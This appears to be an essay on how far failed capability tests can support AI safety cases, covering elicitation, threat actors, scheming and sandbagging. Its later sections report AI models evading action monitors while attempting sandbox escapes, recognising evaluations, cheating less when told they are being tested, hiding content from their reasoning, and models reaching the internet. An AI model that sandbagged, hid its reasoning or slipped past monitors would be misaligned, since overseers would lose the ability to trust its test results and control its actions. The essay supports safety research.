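AI systems may also struggle with different tasks than people do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genomic data might detect biological threats that people would miss. This weakens the step in the hacking template in which the developer tests only the easiest scenarios, because a model could fail at a task an apprentice finds easy and still succeed at one an expert finds hard.

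The objection is correct if an upper bound means a guarantee. A safety case needs less, because it only has to show that the risk is acceptable. A dangerous hidden ability becomes less likely if several teams try very different tools, the score stops rising with larger budgets, and each failure has a known cause. Barnett and Thiergart seem to underrate this evidence, but they are right that nobody has a reliable method for turning it into a number.

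Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. Tests can in principle show that people can't misuse a model, because the tester needs to find only what attackers could elicit, not everything the model could do. But the testers must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 did not meet this condition.

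### Four ways to answer the objection

Conservative thresholds work well for a model that is far from dangerous. If the threshold is a simple precursor task, a model that fails it can improve a great deal after the test without becoming dangerous. The drawback is that harmless models can also reach the threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use failure on those tests as evidence of inability.

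Another reply is to limit the claim to certain threat actors. Testers can give themselves advantages that most attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, fine-tuning, and help from the developer's engineers. These advantages should be enough to support a claim about amateurs. However, they last only while the weights are secure, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal them. They also point out that the most a state could achieve is classified, so testers can't know what level of capability they have to exceed.

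A state may have little reason to spend months on elicitation if a model is no better than the state's own experts, since using those experts may be easier. Barnett and Thiergart accept this only for models that neither greatly exceed human abilities nor make attacks much cheaper. This reassurance mostly no longer applies to hacking, where a state would surely consider a model like OpenAI's Astra worth the effort.

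Forecasts could help estimate later performance from today's score. Balesni and colleagues would allow a developer to extrapolate from the observed score to the model's ceiling, using the history of improvements in elicitation. But that history includes gains in odds from 1.4-fold to 150-fold, so the forecast range would be so wide that only a model with very low scores would clearly be safe.

Barnett and Thiergart are even more sceptical about forecasting the abilities of future models. Developers usually look for a precursor capability that should appear before the dangerous one. But the gap between the two could be shorter than the interval between tests, or the same advance could produce both at once. A new elicitation method could do this without any new training.

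The last reply is to retest when tools improve. This suits a closed model, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it if a later test goes badly. However, attackers may have a new tool before the developer has tested the model with it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. Among the challenges to a safety claim, they listed growth in capability during the period the claim covers. Goemans and colleagues add that a company has strong commercial incentives not to withdraw a product. Retesting an open-weight model can warn people, but the developer can't take back copies that have already been downloaded.

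### When the model itself is the threat

The reply about limited threat actors does not apply to scheming, where the model itself is the threat actor. Testers cannot assume that they are better at eliciting the model's abilities than the model is at using them. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a much harder problem than misuse.

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors:

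P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can use inability to argue that the first factor is low, because the model can't scheme, or that the last one is, because a scheming model couldn't do enough damage. Both arguments depend on four assumptions:

- The developer has identified all the capabilities that could lead to harm.
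- The tests cover all of them, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in actual use.
- The elicitation gets close to the model's ceiling, or the developer knows how to extrapolate to it.

Only the last is directly about elicitation, but tools affect the others too. A task isn't realistic if it lacks the tools the deployed model will have, and a new tool may enable a harm that nobody had listed.

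Balesni and colleagues also warn against relying on missing affordances, because a highly autonomous system might obtain a tool that nobody meant to give it. For a misuse claim, A_threat contains what the attacker can supply, but for a scheming claim it also contains whatever the model can get for itself. OpenAI's models, for example, found a way onto the internet.

Google DeepMind has tried to make this kind of case. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* presents tests of two abilities that the company considers necessary for successful scheming. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth is its ability to reason about and get around oversight. The company argued that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and applied the argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

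Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity but report that it doesn't define the system it covers. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Without that information, a reader can't compare the test with the deployment. The case also doesn't state what would make it invalid, although Google DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the case to hold.

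The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither failure involved concealment, so a model with access to such a system could cause a disaster even if it failed every stealth test. Its permissions may therefore matter more than its score.

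Anthropic makes a similar claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that the relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that the models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they based METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its tests without repeating them.

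### Can a developer rule out sandbagging?

Complete tools don't help if the model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and less relevant to a safety case about misuse. Developers now take it more seriously. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

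According to Balesni and colleagues, a developer can argue that a model isn't sandbagging by showing that the model is unable to sandbag, that a monitor would catch sandbagging, or that training prevents it. The argument from inability becomes circular if the tests measure the skills that a model would need to sandbag, because the developer can't use failure on those tests as evidence that the model was trying.

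Fine-tuning is the main proposal for prevention. If a model learns from examples of excellent performance on tasks just like those in the test, it should find it hard to go on pretending. This depends on several conditions:

- The model can't resist the training.
- The examples come from a solver at least as good as the model.
- The examples show a method that suits the model. If it solves physics problems best by writing simulations, training it only on algebraic solutions could lower its score.

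The condition about the solver is getting harder to meet. When a model is as good as the best human hackers, few people can write better examples, and nobody can write examples of attacks that haven't been invented.

In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* reports that neither training the models not to refuse nor fine-tuning them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging restored the hidden performance. Anthropic's minimum for elicitation that year included fewer refusals, so a tester could have met that requirement and still missed a sandbagging model. The models in the game were password-locked, and models that develop sandbagging on their own might be easier or harder to catch.

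Balesni and colleagues also suggest comparing a model with its predecessors. If scores have risen steadily with each model and then drop, someone should find out why. This check would flag Astra's zero on OpenAI's protein-binding test.

### Monitoring models that know about the test

The argument from monitoring has weakened in the past year. It works best if a model that plans to underperform has to write the plan down. Balesni and colleagues thought that no developer could yet make this argument for a model able to plan this without any visible intermediate output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

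In a technical report published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives some of the figures:

- Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
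- When researchers asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent ones did so better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.
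- In a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

These results weaken the evidence that a developer can draw from clean transcripts. A 2024 model that had planned to fail would probably have left traces in its reasoning, but this is less safe to assume of Astra. None of the results shows a model sandbagging, however. Solving a maths problem silently is different from silently planning to fail, and the researchers gave the instruction to omit content.

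The 45% success rate in the sandbox excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. Counting those refusals as failures would give a success rate of at most 16%. That figure would be reasonable as a description of how the model behaves, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the model can do.

A model's awareness of a test matters only if it changes the result. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in a test and behave differently once deployed. There is still little evidence on how often awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

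*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Adding one line to the prompt, which told Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating in a single environment, not dangerous skills. The drop for Fable 5.2 reduced the odds of cheating by a factor of about seven. If awareness suppressed hacking performance as much, the bound after 50 failures would rise from 5.8% to about 30% with the same tools.

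However, a model that recognises a test may still try its best, and there is some evidence for this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. But a developer that assumes the model tried its best is relying on the model's alignment, so its case no longer rests on inability alone.

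### Which claims can the tests support?

A failed test best supports a claim of inability when the threat actor is weak, the weights are closed and the model is far below the threshold. The support weakens as any of these conditions changes. The table gives a rough judgement for misuse, assuming competent testers who found no sign of sandbagging.

| Threat actor | Closed weights, kept secure | Open or stolen weights |
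|---|---|---|
| Novice | Yes, if the test includes free public tools and a reasonable margin | Sometimes, if testers also try fine-tuned versions that a novice could download |
| Criminal group with programmers and money | Only with a wide margin, specialist toolkits, large budgets and frequent retesting | Rarely |
| State programme | Not from test results alone | No |

Testers can realistically give a closed model everything a novice could, and more. They can add public toolkits, turn off refusals and let an expert operate the agent. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the claim that a novice couldn't use it for the same task is convincing until better tools appear. The claim is even stronger if the obstacle is something software can't supply, such as hands-on laboratory skill.

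A criminal group can write its own scaffold and spend heavily on inference. Testers can match this by trying several scaffolds, providing toolkits like Incalmo, and raising the inference budget until the score stops rising. A failed test with only a command line and 2.5 million tokens doesn't support a claim of inability. Even a good test would soon need repeating, because one new toolkit could erase the whole margin.

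Claims about states and other very well-resourced teams need evidence beyond tests. In its recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which requires functionally replacing rare expert talent. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because the safeguards would still offer some protection if the judgement were wrong.

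An open-weight release removes that second layer, since users can remove the safeguards. The developer also loses control over which tools people use, how they fine-tune the model and how long the claim must hold. Next year, a novice may be able to download a much better agent that runs on the same weights. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people keep copies. Only a model with very limited abilities in the relevant subject is likely to have a margin that wide.
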